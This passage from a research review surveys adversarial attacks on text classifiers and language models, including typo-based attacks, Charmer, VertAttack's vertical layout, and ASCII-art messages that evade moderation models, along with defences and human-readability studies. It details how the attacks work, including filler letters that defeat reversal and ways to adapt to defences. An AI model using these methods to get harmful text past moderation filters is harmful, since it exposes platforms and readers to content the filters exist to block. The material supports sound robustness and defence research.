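Li and colleagues tested both attacks on the 2018 versions of commercial sentiment services and on fastText, a downloadable classifier from Facebook. The table gives the attacks' success rates on Rotten Tomatoes before and after a spelling corrector was run on the attacked texts. Each text was made using the same system it was tested on. Texts made on other models fooled these systems much less often.

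| System | Accuracy before | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | DeepWordBug, corrected | TextBugger, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 76.7% | 67.3% | 86.9% | 26.9% | 38.2% |
| IBM Watson | 84.0% | 70.8% | 98.8% | 17.7% | 36.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 67.5% | 71.3% | 96.8% | 13.8% | 30.8% |
| Amazon AWS | 73.9% | 69.1% | 95.7% | 22.1% | 31.1% |
| Facebook fastText | 89.5% | 37.0% | 65.5% | 10.2% | 28.6% |

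Before correction, TextBugger beat DeepWordBug on every system. Azure's accuracy fell to about 2% under TextBugger and 19% under DeepWordBug, if the success rates count only reviews that Azure first labelled correctly. TextBugger also changed fewer words. On Azure, it changed 4.2% of them according to the results table and 7% according to the text, or one or two words in an average review of 32. It did better because it tests five edits per word, while DeepWordBug makes one at random.

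Li and colleagues measured the random-edit baseline's success rate of about 2% on three models they trained themselves, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for the commercial services.

Li and colleagues' comparison set a tighter limit on DeepWordBug than its original tests had. It could change 10% of the words, or about three per review, whereas Gao and colleagues had allowed 30 character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later ran both attacks on BERT with their default settings. DeepWordBug did better on two datasets, with 81.4% against 68.5% on film-review sentences and 60.5% against 50.9% on AG News. TextBugger led on three datasets of paired texts, though on one of them by less than a percentage point. It also kept its AG News texts closer to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.78. TextBugger chooses its edits better, but DeepWordBug benefits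 from its loose limit.

### Can a spelling corrector undo the attack?

The obvious objection to character-level attacks is that software has corrected typos for decades. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (Pal and Tople, 2020) argues that spellcheckers easily detect even a single changed character.

The last two columns of the table above partly support them. Li and colleagues ran the attacked reviews through Microsoft's context-aware spelling service before submitting them, and TextBugger's success rate on Azure fell from 96.8% to 30.8%, while DeepWordBug's fell from 71.3% to 13.8%. The corrector stopped most of the attacks that had worked, but nearly a third of TextBugger's attacks still succeeded.

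The corrector reversed fewer than 10% of word replacements, the lowest rate for any type of edit. The easiest edits to repair were inserted spaces on IMDB and deleted letters on abusive comments. These attacks were not designed to evade the corrector, and Li and colleagues note that an attacker who expected one could use more word replacements. That would make TextBugger stronger by turning it into a word substitution attack.

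Deleting more letters also helps the attack. Gao and colleagues put a free autocorrect program in front of a word-based network with 88.45% accuracy on AG News.

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | With autocorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| Swap two letters | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.28% | 74.85% |
| Delete one letter | 14.06% | 62.43% |
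| Substitute two letters | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Delete two letters | 14.25% | 33.67% |

A word with an extra letter still contains all its original letters, so the correction program can recover it more easily than a word missing two letters, which may have several plausible originals. After two deletions per word, the network classified the corrected text with 33.67% accuracy, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. These deletions also leave human readers with less information.

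Pruthi and colleagues built a small network that corrects misspelled words. It takes the first letter of each word, the last letter, and an unordered count of the letters between them, and uses the sentence to predict the intended word. Swapping inner letters cannot affect it, because the count stays the same. The most robust version replaces words it cannot identify with a neutral word such as "a".

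With this corrector in front of BERT, accuracy under the most damaging single edit rose from 45.8% to 75.0%. An off-the-shelf spellchecker raised it to 67.0%, and training BERT on attacked examples raised it only to 47.0%. Another version of the corrector, which used a second network for unfamiliar words, got fewer words wrong (6.9% instead of 10.6%) but protected BERT slightly less well, with an accuracy of 73.0%. This version could produce a wider range of outputs, which again gave the attacker more to choose from.

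Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, tried to remove that choice. Their method gives words that share a possible typo the same code and trains the classifier on the codes. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so if they share a code, that typo makes no difference. Grouping too many words would leave the classifier unable to tell them apart, so the method balances resistance to typos against keeping words distinct.

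Each word and its allowed typos can map to only a few codes, so Jones and colleagues could calculate exactly how many texts keep the right label under every allowed combination of typos. They allowed one typo in every word, which is much harsher than one or two edits per sentence, and an average of 71.3% of texts kept the right label across six tasks. BERT with the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues scored only 35.3% against a simple greedy attack with the same limit.

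### Charmer and the case for stronger character attacks

By 2024, many researchers considered character-level attacks weak because of defences like these. Abad Rocamora and colleagues dispute this with an attack called Charmer, which searches over characters directly instead of choosing a word first.

Charmer can edit a text of n characters in 2n + 1 places (11 for "Hello"): the characters themselves, the gaps between them, and the two ends. It puts a space in each place, or removes the space if there already is one, and measures how much this hurts the classifier. At each of the 20 most sensitive places, it tries every character of the alphabet and a deletion, then makes the single most damaging of these edits. It measures all the places again and repeats, making up to 10 edits per text, or 20 on AG News.

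The search uses many queries. A film-review sentence in the tests has an average of about 214 places to edit, so one edit would take more than 1,200 queries with an alphabet of 50 characters. A faster version tries characters in only one place. The table shows success rates and the average number of character edits on BERT and on Llama 2, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters. Charmer's figures for Llama 2 come from the faster version.

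| Attack | BERT, AG News | Edits | BERT, film reviews | Edits | Llama 2, film reviews | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 29.9% | 20.7 | 69.6% | 12.2 | 57.9% | 12.1 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 81.4% | 3.7 | 50.8% | 5.2 |
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 68.5% | 6.0 | 41.9% | 9.0 |
| TextFooler | 79.0% | 53.2 | 95.2% | 17.2 | 85.8% | 20.9 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 100.0% | 1.5 | 95.5% | 2.6 |

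Charmer needed fewer than two character edits on average to change BERT's classification of a film-review sentence. The figures for the older attacks deserve some caution, because BERT-Attack's 29.9% success rate on AG News is far below the roughly 89% implied by its original paper. The default version used in this test was probably much weaker. Charmer's results still show that typos can fool BERT almost every time if the attacker searches hard enough.

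Charmer also exposed a weakness in both spelling defences, which rely on the attacker never editing a word twice, leaving its first and last letters alone, skipping words of fewer than four letters, and using only lowercase English letters. With these restrictions, Charmer succeeded 70.34% of the time against the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues and 0.96% of the time against the shared codes. Without them, it succeeded every time against both.

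Dropping one rule was often enough for the attack to succeed. Against the shared codes, Charmer's success rate rose to 98.09% when only the lowercase-letter rule was dropped, and to 88.93% when only the rule against changing first letters was dropped. Allowing edits to short words made no difference. The rules exist because people read words more easily when the first and last letters are in place, but real attackers need not follow them. TextBugger already inserted spaces and digits in 2018. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that a single word may lose its meaning under Charmer's edits, as long as the sentence keeps its overall meaning.

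Most of this work concerns English. Wang and colleagues adapted typos to Chinese by replacing characters with others that look or sound the same. With white-box access, these replacements fooled a BERT classifier of Chinese news 96.6% of the time, more than twice the rate of their English typos on Yelp. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* notes that researchers have tested such attacks much less in languages with several writing systems, such as Japanese.

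### Defences beyond spelling correction

*CharBERT* (2020) gives the classifier information about characters as well as sub-words. On misspelled test sets, ordinary BERT's performance fell by more than 30%. CharBERT lost less performance than BERT did with adversarial training or a typo corrector. Those tests used simple letter edits and predate Charmer.

Another option is to train the classifier on a stronger attack, though a defence against character-level attacks may not work against word-level ones, or vice versa. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on texts that Charmer had altered by one character, Charmer's success rate with a single edit fell from 64.0% to 20.3%. Accuracy on unaltered film reviews dropped from 92.4% to 87.2%, and TextFooler's success rate stayed at 95%. Training on a word-level attack reduced TextFooler's success rate to 71.4% but left the model slightly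 more vulnerable to typos.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to untried attacks. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) provides a guarantee with LipsLev, a method for training convolutional classifiers, which scan a text with small filters. LipsLev limits how much the classifier's scores can change with each character inserted, deleted or replaced. If the winning label's lead is larger than this limit allows k edits to close, no attack with k edits can succeed. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), training enforces the limit by dividing each layer's output by the most that the layer can amplify a change.

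On AG News, LipsLev guaranteed a correct label for 38.80% of texts against any single edit and for 13.93% against any two. These figures are lower bounds, since a text without a guarantee may still withstand every attack. The guarantees cover far fewer than the 30 edits DeepWordBug allows, and they apply to convolutional networks rather than BERT.

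## Rearranging words on the page: VertAttack

A layout attack keeps the letters of a word but moves them around the page. Readers can put the word back together by eye, while a classifier processes the characters line by line. A spelling corrector can't undo the attack, because the letters are all correct and only their positions are unusual.

Like VertAttack, TextBugger can add white space, as in "f oolish", but the letters stay on one line and in order, so closing the gap restores the word. Look-alike attacks keep the arrangement and change the characters, for example by writing "@" for "a".

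*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a borderline case in Chinese. It splits characters into their visible parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口, or replaces the parts with similar symbols from other scripts. People shown the altered forms in isolation named the original character 99.13% of the time, but the accuracy of 12 language models at moderating Chinese texts fell by 5.0 percentage points. This attack belongs with the look-alike attacks because it changes the characters the computer receives but hardly moves the shapes on the page.

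Researchers also use "layout attack" to mean tampering with the position data of scanned documents. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, studied models that extract information from forms and receipts. These models receive each word with the coordinates of a box around it, and the attacker shifts the boxes. On a set of forms, shifting the boxes alone cut one model's score by about 13%. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa receive no coordinates, so an attacker can affect them only through the text's characters, including spaces and line breaks.

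### How VertAttack rewrites a text

VertAttack, which Rusert published in June 2024, writes the most important words from top to bottom. The change is easy to see, but Rusert argues that it need not be subtle, because the attacker wants to get a message past an automatic filter to other people, who only have to understand it.

VertAttack follows the usual greedy loop. Each time the loop selects a word, the program rewrites the text with all the words selected so far written vertically.

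The first line of the rewritten text holds the first letter of each chosen word and the whole of every other word. The second line holds the second letter of each chosen word, and so on until the longest chosen word ends. Under every word that stays horizontal, the program puts as many spaces as the word has letters, to keep the columns straight.

Suppose the attacker has chosen "charming" and "funny" in the review from the earlier examples. Before the attack, it reads:

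```
a charming and often funny film
```

Afterwards, it looks like this:

```
a c and often f film
  h           u
  a           n
  r           n
  m           y
  i
  n
  g
```

The new version has exactly the same letters but at least 65 more spaces and line breaks. This is far more than the one or two character edits for which LipsLev can guarantee a correct label.

A long text would produce very long lines, so VertAttack has a width setting that limits how many words it arranges at a time. With a width of 10, it splits a 100-word text into ten blocks, rewrites each block separately and puts the blocks one below another. With a width of 3, the example would become two blocks, and the remaining letters of "charming" would run down between the line "a c and" and the line that starts with "often".

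Unlike BERT-Attack and TextBugger, VertAttack has only one thing to do to a word, so it needs a single query to test each change. Most of its queries go into ranking the words again after every change. For a text of n words, turning k of them takes

1 + k(n + 1) − k(k − 1)/2

queries. The example takes 14. Turning every word of a 20-word review takes 231, and turning every word of a 200-word text would take about 20,300, compared with a few hundred for BERT-Attack on reviews of about that length. Rusert calls word selection the least efficient part of the attack. The experiments allowed one hour per text, and a text that ran out of time counted as a failed attack and stayed unchanged.

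### What the classifier receives

A classifier receives the lines one after another. With the white space reduced to single spaces, the example becomes "a c and often f film h u a n r n m y i n g". The six words have turned into 17 pieces, and both words of praise, "charming" and "funny", are gone. Their letters alternate for four lines, which makes the order of the letters within each word hard to follow. Some of the pieces also have a meaning of their own. For example, the third letter of "charming" looks like the article "a".

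Some tokenizers produce even more pieces. *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of Llama 3.1, a large language model, encodes "vertical" as one token but splits it into 15 when the letters are written vertically. That would match the eight letters and the seven gaps between them.

Writing a word vertically is therefore close to deleting it and scattering some stray letters through the text. This suits VertAttack's way of choosing words, which ranks them by the effect of deleting them.

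Rusert also found that BERT was more accurate on texts where VertAttack had turned a larger share of the words vertical. Rusert's partial explanation is that other attacks can add to the confusion by introducing new words, which VertAttack never does. A simpler explanation is that the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. It makes no further changes to texts that BERT misclassifies after one or two, so the heavily altered texts are mostly those that BERT kept classifying correctly.

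### How the effect depends on the tokenizer

VertAttack adds a lot of white space, so the obvious defence is to remove it. Rusert tested this on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews by collapsing every run of white space to a single space before classification. The table gives each model's accuracy on texts generated to attack that same model, under this defence and two others.

| Defence | Does the attack take it into account? | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
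|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | – | 85.4% | 84.8% | 88.6% |
| None | – | 6.7% | 14.7% | 25.8% |
| Collapse white space | no | 6.7% | 29.7% | 59.8% |
| Collapse white space | yes | 6.7% | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Word segmentation | no | 37.8% | 49.2% | 62.8% |
| Word segmentation | yes | 10.0% | 4.7% | 8.2% |
| Reversal | no | 84.4% | 84.3% | 87.3% |

Collapsing the white space raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 25.8% to 59.8% but left BERT's at 6.7%. BERT's accuracy also stayed at 46.0% on texts made with ALBERT and 56.3% on texts made with RoBERTa.

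The tokenizers probably explain the difference. BERT's tokenizer converts every white-space character to a plain space and then splits the text at the spaces, according to *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), the documentation published with BERT's code. Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer*, a reimplementation of this procedure in another programming language, reduces all white space to single spaces. BERT therefore gets the same tokens whether words are separated by one space or by a line break and 14 spaces, so collapsing the white space doesn't change them.

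RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps more of the layout. It treats spaces as parts of tokens, so "Hello" has one token ID at the start of a text and another after a space, according to Hugging Face's *RoBERTa* documentation. Long runs of spaces probably reach RoBERTa as extra tokens that rarely occur in ordinary reviews. Some of the attack's effect on RoBERTa would then come from the padding and would disappear if the padding were removed.

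This explanation is an inference from the documentation, since Rusert did not compare the tokens. The identical BERT figures support it, because identical tokens would produce them. ALBERT's accuracy rose from 14.7% to 29.7%, so some of the white space apparently affected ALBERT too.

Even RoBERTa's 59.8% is a weak recovery. Always guessing the more common label would be right for 53.3% of these reviews.

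### Why a defence works better when the attacker does not know about it

The second defence in the table, word segmentation, removes the white space and uses a software library to split the letters back into words. This is difficult because the first letter of a vertical word is on the top line and the rest are on the lines below. If "charming" were the only vertical word in the example, its remaining letters would read as "h a r m i n g", and the library might well join them into "harming".

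Segmentation nevertheless raised BERT's accuracy from 6.7% to 37.8% and ALBERT's from 14.7% to 49.2%. Much of this gain arose because the attack's source model did not use segmentation. When Rusert reran the attack with segmentation built into that model, the accuracies fell to 10.0% and 4.7%.

Cleaning text before classifying it changes the target model. Suppose an attacker alters a text until classifier f mislabels the result, x′. If the website first cleans the text with a program g, its answer is f(g(x′)), which the attacker has never checked. The source model is f, but the target model is f combined with g. Rusert points out that this turns a same-model attack into a transfer attack. Consistent with this, accuracy when the attacker does not expect segmentation is 37.8% to 62.8%, close to the 43.8% to 62.3% for texts made with a different model and then segmented.

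Once the attacker includes g in the source model, source and target match again and the advantage is gone. With white space collapsed, RoBERTa's accuracy under the adapted attack was 9.4%, lower than the 25.8% it had with no defence. Collapsing white space never gave BERT this advantage, because it does not change BERT's tokens, so source and target already matched.

An attacker who can query the website does not need to know what g is, because the returned scores already include its effect and the greedy search adapts to it. Not knowing g matters only when the attacker prepares texts on another system.

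### Reversing the attack, and filler letters

Reversal instead tries to restore the original text. Rusert's program splits the text into lines and treats any line that contains a word of more than one letter as an original line. It treats lines made up only of single letters as parts of vertical words, and adds each letter to whatever stands above it in the last original line. The program cannot assume that only the top line is original, because the width setting puts more lines of ordinary text lower down.

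This brought the accuracy back to between 84% and 87%, within about 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy without an attack. It did almost as well on texts made with other models, where accuracy ranged from 82.6% to 88.4%. Most of the remaining errors probably come from texts that VertAttack had turned entirely vertical. These texts have no line with a longer word, so the program cannot detect where a new line of text begins.

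The attacker responds by filling some of the padding with random letters, which Rusert calls chaff. Each space in the padding has a fixed chance of becoming a letter, except for spaces next to a vertical word and spaces that were in the original text. The table shows each model's accuracy on texts generated to attack it, after the reversal program has processed them.

| Chance of filler | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
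|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 78.6% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| 20% | 48.7% | 47.1% | 50.2% |
| 30% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 40.5% |
| 60% | 27.7% | 28.9% | 35.9% |

The reversal program cannot distinguish filler from the letters of a vertical word. A stray "k" below "and" turns it into "andk", and two filler letters side by side look like a word, so the program wrongly treats the whole line as original text. Without reversal, filler helps the attack little. Adding 30% filler lowered BERT's accuracy only from 6.7% to 5.8% and raised ALBERT's from 14.7% to 19.6%.

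Reversal still offers some protection if the attacker used a different source model. At 30% filler, accuracy on such texts was 58% to 66% with reversal and 42% to 56% without it.

Filler also makes the columns harder for people to read. In Rusert's test, the share of reviews that most readers labelled correctly fell from 77% for plain vertical text to 47% with 30% filler. An attacker can therefore defeat reversal only by making the message much less likely to be understood. Filler levels of 5% or 10% might be a better compromise, but Rusert reports human results for filler only at 30%.

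### Reading the text from an image

People can read a vertical word because they look at the page, so a classifier might do better if it also started from a picture of the page. Rusert converted the attacked reviews to images, extracted the text with Tesseract, an open-source optical character recognition (OCR) program, and classified the extracted text.

| Text made and tested on | Before OCR | After OCR |
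|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.7% | 40.5% |
| ALBERT | 13.6% | 35.7% |
| RoBERTa | 9.4% | 37.7% |

Rusert describes the classifiers in this test as using word segmentation, but the middle column shows results for the attack adapted to collapsed white space. The improvement for RoBERTa therefore starts from 9.4%, not from the original attack's 25.8%.

All of these accuracies are still worse than always guessing the more common label. When the source and target models differed, OCR had almost no effect on accuracy, which stayed between 44% and 49%. This suggests that OCR mainly disturbed the attacker's tuning, as an unexpected defence would, and seldom put the vertical words back together. A program that reads an image line by line returns the text's scattered letters unchanged. Rusert adds that an attacker could include OCR in the source model, which would probably lower the accuracies again.

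### Websites that remove the layout

Unlike the other attacks, VertAttack needs the website to display its spaces and line breaks. Rusert warns that some sites remove the extra ones, and readers would then see the same row of loose letters that the classifier receives. A site that removes them before displaying the text therefore stops the attacker from reaching readers, even if its classifier is still fooled. Removing them only from the copy that goes to a BERT classifier does not help, because the classifier already receives the letters in a row.

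The columns also depend on the typeface. VertAttack pads by counting characters, which aligns the columns if all characters are equally wide. In most ordinary typefaces an "i" is narrower than an "m", so a word's letters shift sideways from one line to the next. Narrow phone screens can also wrap the longer lines.

Rusert suggests posting the text as an image, which preserves the layout and forces the website to extract the text before classifying it. However, many discussions and review forms accept only text. The human readers in Rusert's study saw images so that their devices could not change the layout, so their results are little evidence of how well vertical text keeps its layout on real websites. There was also no dataset of vertical texts that people had written to get past a filter, so VertAttack simulates what such people might do.

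### Layout attacks and defences since VertAttack

Later attacks go beyond writing single words vertically. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides a harmful message inside harmless text by combining vertical, diagonal or irregular placement with visual emphasis. Two rounds of user studies first identify the arrangements that people recognize most reliably, and the attack chooses only among those. VertAttack instead searches for texts that fool the classifier and checks afterwards whether people can read them.

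In tests on thirteen moderation systems, people recognized over 86% of the hidden messages, while the systems detected fewer than 1%. The attack needed three queries per text, compared with 14 for VertAttack on a six-word review. It probably works partly because the harmless text gives the classifier coherent input. VertAttack adds no such text and leaves only the rest of the original.

A related attack draws each letter as a large shape made of smaller characters, known as ASCII art. This is not strictly a layout attack, because the original letters are no longer in the text. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2024), in *Read Over the Lines*, wrote 26 toxic phrases in 269 such typefaces, and none of the ten language models they tested identified the phrases as toxic. Most of the models could detect ordinary ASCII art, so a website could block all of it, though this would also block harmless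 drawings. However, GPT-4o did not detect the ASCII art when the shapes were made of ordinary sentences.

Berezin and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 to read the drawings. The attack's success rate on the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 100% to 18%, but only when the typefaces were new and the phrases were familiar. The model had trouble with new phrases, and attacks using letters filled with sentences still succeeded 96% of the time. Reversal is similarly weak against filler, because a defence fitted to one arrangement fails when the attacker changes the arrangement.

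*VBSF* (2025) describes a more developed visual defence, a spam filter that renders an email as the recipient would see it, extracts the text with OCR and classifies the result. This helps against spammers who hide words in the email's code, because the filter receives only what appears on the screen. Rusert's OCR test suggests that it would help less against vertical words, unless the OCR program can also read downwards.

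Models that interpret images directly may avoid that step, but their results depend on how the image is prepared. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026) reports that they can miss harmful words in ASCII art when the image is large. Shrinking the image blurs the small characters together and can make the big letters easier to recognize. Berezin and colleagues had proposed shrinking images for the same reason, but warned that a filter that reads only the big letters would miss toxic text written in the small ones. In *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview read ASCII art better than the other models tested, whether it received the characters as text or as an image. Wang and colleagues treat images as a second way to test a model rather than a general remedy, because images preserve shapes that tokenizers handle badly but add recognition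 errors.

Language models can also learn from instructions to undo the layout. Li and colleagues found that three worked examples of reassembling vertical words brought GPT-4 and GPT-4o close to their normal accuracy, but asking them to think step by step made little difference.

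## Whether people still read the original meaning

BERT-Attack, TextBugger and VertAttack all rely on people still understanding the original message. If an edit changes both the correct label and the classifier's answer, the classifier has made no mistake. Anyone can flip the label of a film review by replacing "amazing" with "awful", as Xu, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Elephant in the Room* (2020).

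### Label preservation and its lookalikes

The condition that rules out such cases is label preservation. Write h(x) for the label that people give to text x, and f(x) for the classifier's label. An attack that turns x into x′ succeeds only if

f(x) = h(x), h(x′) = h(x), and f(x′) ≠ h(x′).

A program can compare the classifier's labels with those in the dataset, but only people can establish that h(x′) = h(x). Most published success rates are calculated on the assumption that this equality holds.

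Keeping the meaning and keeping the correct label are separate requirements. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. In reviews, swaps often change the meaning but keep the label. TextFooler once replaced "ride" with "motorbike" in praise of a film, which spoiled the sentence but left the reviewer's opinion clear.

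Researchers often check whether the grammar is correct, whether readers notice the change, or whether a program rates the two texts as similar, instead of checking whether people still read the original meaning. The table applies these tests to the phrase "a good film", using illustrative entries rather than measurements.

| Change | Right label | Grammar and spelling | Noticeable? | Similarity score |
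|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" becomes "bad" | reversed | correct | no | often high |
| "good" becomes "godo" | kept | one error | yes, but looks like a typo | varies |
| "good" written vertically | kept, if readers can follow it | words unchanged | very | probably low |
| "good" becomes "superb" | kept for positive/negative, perhaps not for star ratings | correct | no | often high |
| "good" becomes "tolerable" | doubtful | correct | no | often high |

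Replacing "good" with "bad" meets every criterion except preserving the label. It even gets a high similarity score, because, as Chiang and Lee showed, the score barely separates antonyms from synonyms. In a real example from *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery" in a sentence from a research paper, which left the sentence fluent but reversed its meaning.

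People can miss a change in meaning too if the question is unclear. In a test by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. The researchers then added a note that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit the same context.

Whether a change must also go unnoticed depends on what the attacker wants. Odd wording in a phishing email may put the victim on guard, but Morris and colleagues observe that people who download an illegally shared document may know that someone has altered it and not care. Rusert applies this reasoning to VertAttack and adds that requiring changes to go unnoticed would rule out nearly all character-level attacks.

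### Human studies of the three attacks

The original papers on all three attacks asked people to label altered texts. The table gives the share that people labelled correctly.

| Attack | Texts | Originals | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | IMDB film reviews, 100 of each kind | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack | MNLI sentence pairs, 100 of each kind | 90% | 70% |
| TextBugger | IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments, 500 of each kind | 95.5% | 94.9% |
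| VertAttack | 100 Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 81% | 77% |
| VertAttack with 30% filler letters | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 81% | 47% |

For BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues mixed original and altered texts and took the majority label of three annotators. The annotators also rated the grammar of the IMDB reviews, which fell only from 3.9 to 3.7 out of 5. The 20-point fall in their labeling accuracy on MNLI is more serious. Li and colleagues explain that the two sentences in each pair share many words, so replacing one makes it harder to judge how the sentences relate. This accounts for the fall, but it also means that the attack obscured the right answer for people as well as for the classifier.

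The TextBugger study was larger, with 3,177 annotations from 297 online workers. Li and colleagues used only altered texts that had fooled a classifier, half of them made with white-box access. They report that nearly all the workers' mistakes, on both original and altered texts, concerned a few ambiguous texts. The workers also marked anything that looked suspicious, and found 30.1% of the attack's edits and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to spot and whole-word replacements the hardest. Workers usually noticed "0" in place of "o" but seldom "1" in place of "l".

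For VertAttack, Rusert showed each review to three workers as an image and took the majority label. The instructions did not mention reading downwards. The small loss in accuracy came entirely from negative reviews, where the number of correct labels fell from 41 to 36 out of 52. For positive reviews, the number rose from 40 to 41 out of 48.

That four-point gap is within sampling error. With two independent sets of 100 reviews, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 11 points in either direction. Rusert used the same 100 reviews twice, which allows a sharper test. At least five reviews must have gone from right to wrong and at least one from wrong to right. If vertical writing made no difference, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. Any further changes must have cancelled out, which would make the gap even more likely to arise by chance. The result is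 compatible with both no loss and a true loss of ten points. BERT-Attack's six-point gap on IMDB is equally inconclusive, but its 20-point gap on MNLI is too large to attribute to chance.

The fall to 47% with filler letters is also far too large to be chance. Rusert argues that the texts remain readable, since at least one of the three workers chose the right label for 83% of them. However, if three people guessed at random between two labels, at least one would be right for 87.5% of texts, and the majority would be right half the time. The only sign that some reviews stayed readable is that all three workers were right on 23%, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

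These studies don't support ranking the three attacks by readability. People found even the original texts easier in some studies than in others. BERT-Attack left readers about 200 original words in an average IMDB review, but in a Rotten Tomatoes review of about 20 words, one adjective may express the whole opinion. TextBugger's readers were also looking for suspicious words, which encourages close reading, while VertAttack's readers had to work out an unfamiliar layout without help. A fair ranking would need to test all three attacks with the same readers, instructions and source texts, and none of these studies included the other two attacks.

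### The case against word substitutions

Researchers who had not designed the attacks got less favourable results for word substitution. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine such attacks, using film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Participants labelled each text, said whether they thought a computer had altered it, and later compared altered texts with their originals. The table shows the results for four of the attacks and the average for all nine.

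| Texts | Labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

People were less suspicious of BAE's texts than of those from the other three attacks in the table, but the labels they gave BAE's texts were little better than guesses. TextFooler's texts aroused more suspicion but nearly always kept their original label. How natural a text seems therefore does not establish whether it has kept its original label.

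Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. This overstates the damage, because people also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts. After subtracting such errors, BERT-Attack lowers people's accuracy by about 18 percentage points, which is still three times the drop its designers found on IMDB.

Some of the difference comes from study design. Dyrmishi and colleagues used much shorter texts and counted individual answers, while BERT-Attack used majority votes, which cancel out some individual mistakes. If three readers each had a 71.1% chance of being right and made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 80% of the time.

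The suspicion figures need more caution than the label figures. The questionnaire told participants that a program had replaced words in some texts, so they were looking for signs of it. The researchers also chose lightly and heavily altered texts in roughly equal numbers, although BERT-Attack often needs only a few changes. Heavier alteration increased suspicion but had no measurable effect on whether people gave the right label.

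Hauser and colleagues make the much stronger claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE fail to preserve meaning. They collected 100 replacements from each attack and showed workers each one with some of the surrounding text. The workers rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). BERT-Attack's replacements averaged 2.55, and only 7% scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). TextFooler did best, with 24% above 5.

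Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete texts were acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, the estimate is

share of valid attacks = p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

When q is 0.07, a text with one replacement has a 7% chance of being valid, and a text with two has about a 0.5% chance. The overall estimate was below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 4% for TextFooler.

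The formula assumes that each replacement is good or bad independently of the others in the same text. Hauser and colleagues believe this makes the estimate too high, since readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But it could also make the estimate too low, because some sentences offer many harmless substitutes and others offer none, so good replacements may cluster. Suppose every text has two replacements and 24% of all replacements are acceptable. Independence implies that about 6% of texts are valid, but if the good replacements always occur together, 24% are.

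A larger difficulty is that this test requires more than keeping the original label. People gave the right label to 71% of BERT-Attack's texts in one study, while fewer than 2% passed the meaning test in the other. Both results can be roughly right, because many of BERT-Attack's replacements change what a sentence means without reversing the reviewer's opinion of the film. Such a text can still expose a real error in a sentiment classifier, but it isn't the faithful paraphrase that the attack's designers promised.

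Another measurement by Hauser and colleagues suggests why BERT-Attack sometimes changes a text's true label. On AG News, 66% of the words it removed were most frequent in the text's true topic, compared with 23% of the words it inserted. The attack thus tends to replace words typical of the true topic with words typical of another, and after enough swaps the new label becomes a reasonable answer.

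Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving meaning, grammar and the labels that people assign. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues supports the claim about labels. But judges recruited by Morris and colleagues gave TextFooler an average of 3.28 out of 5 for preserving meaning, where 4 means agreeing that the meaning is the same. A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered version than in the original for half the texts. Morris and colleagues attribute earlier, more favourable results partly to vague questions, such as whether two texts are "similar". Two long reviews that differ by a few words are similar even if one of those words reverses the opinion.

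Defenders of these attacks can reply that no single standard suits every use. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept this and say they do not aim to show that any attack is worse than claimed. They ask researchers to specify whom the altered text has to convince and to choose tests accordingly.

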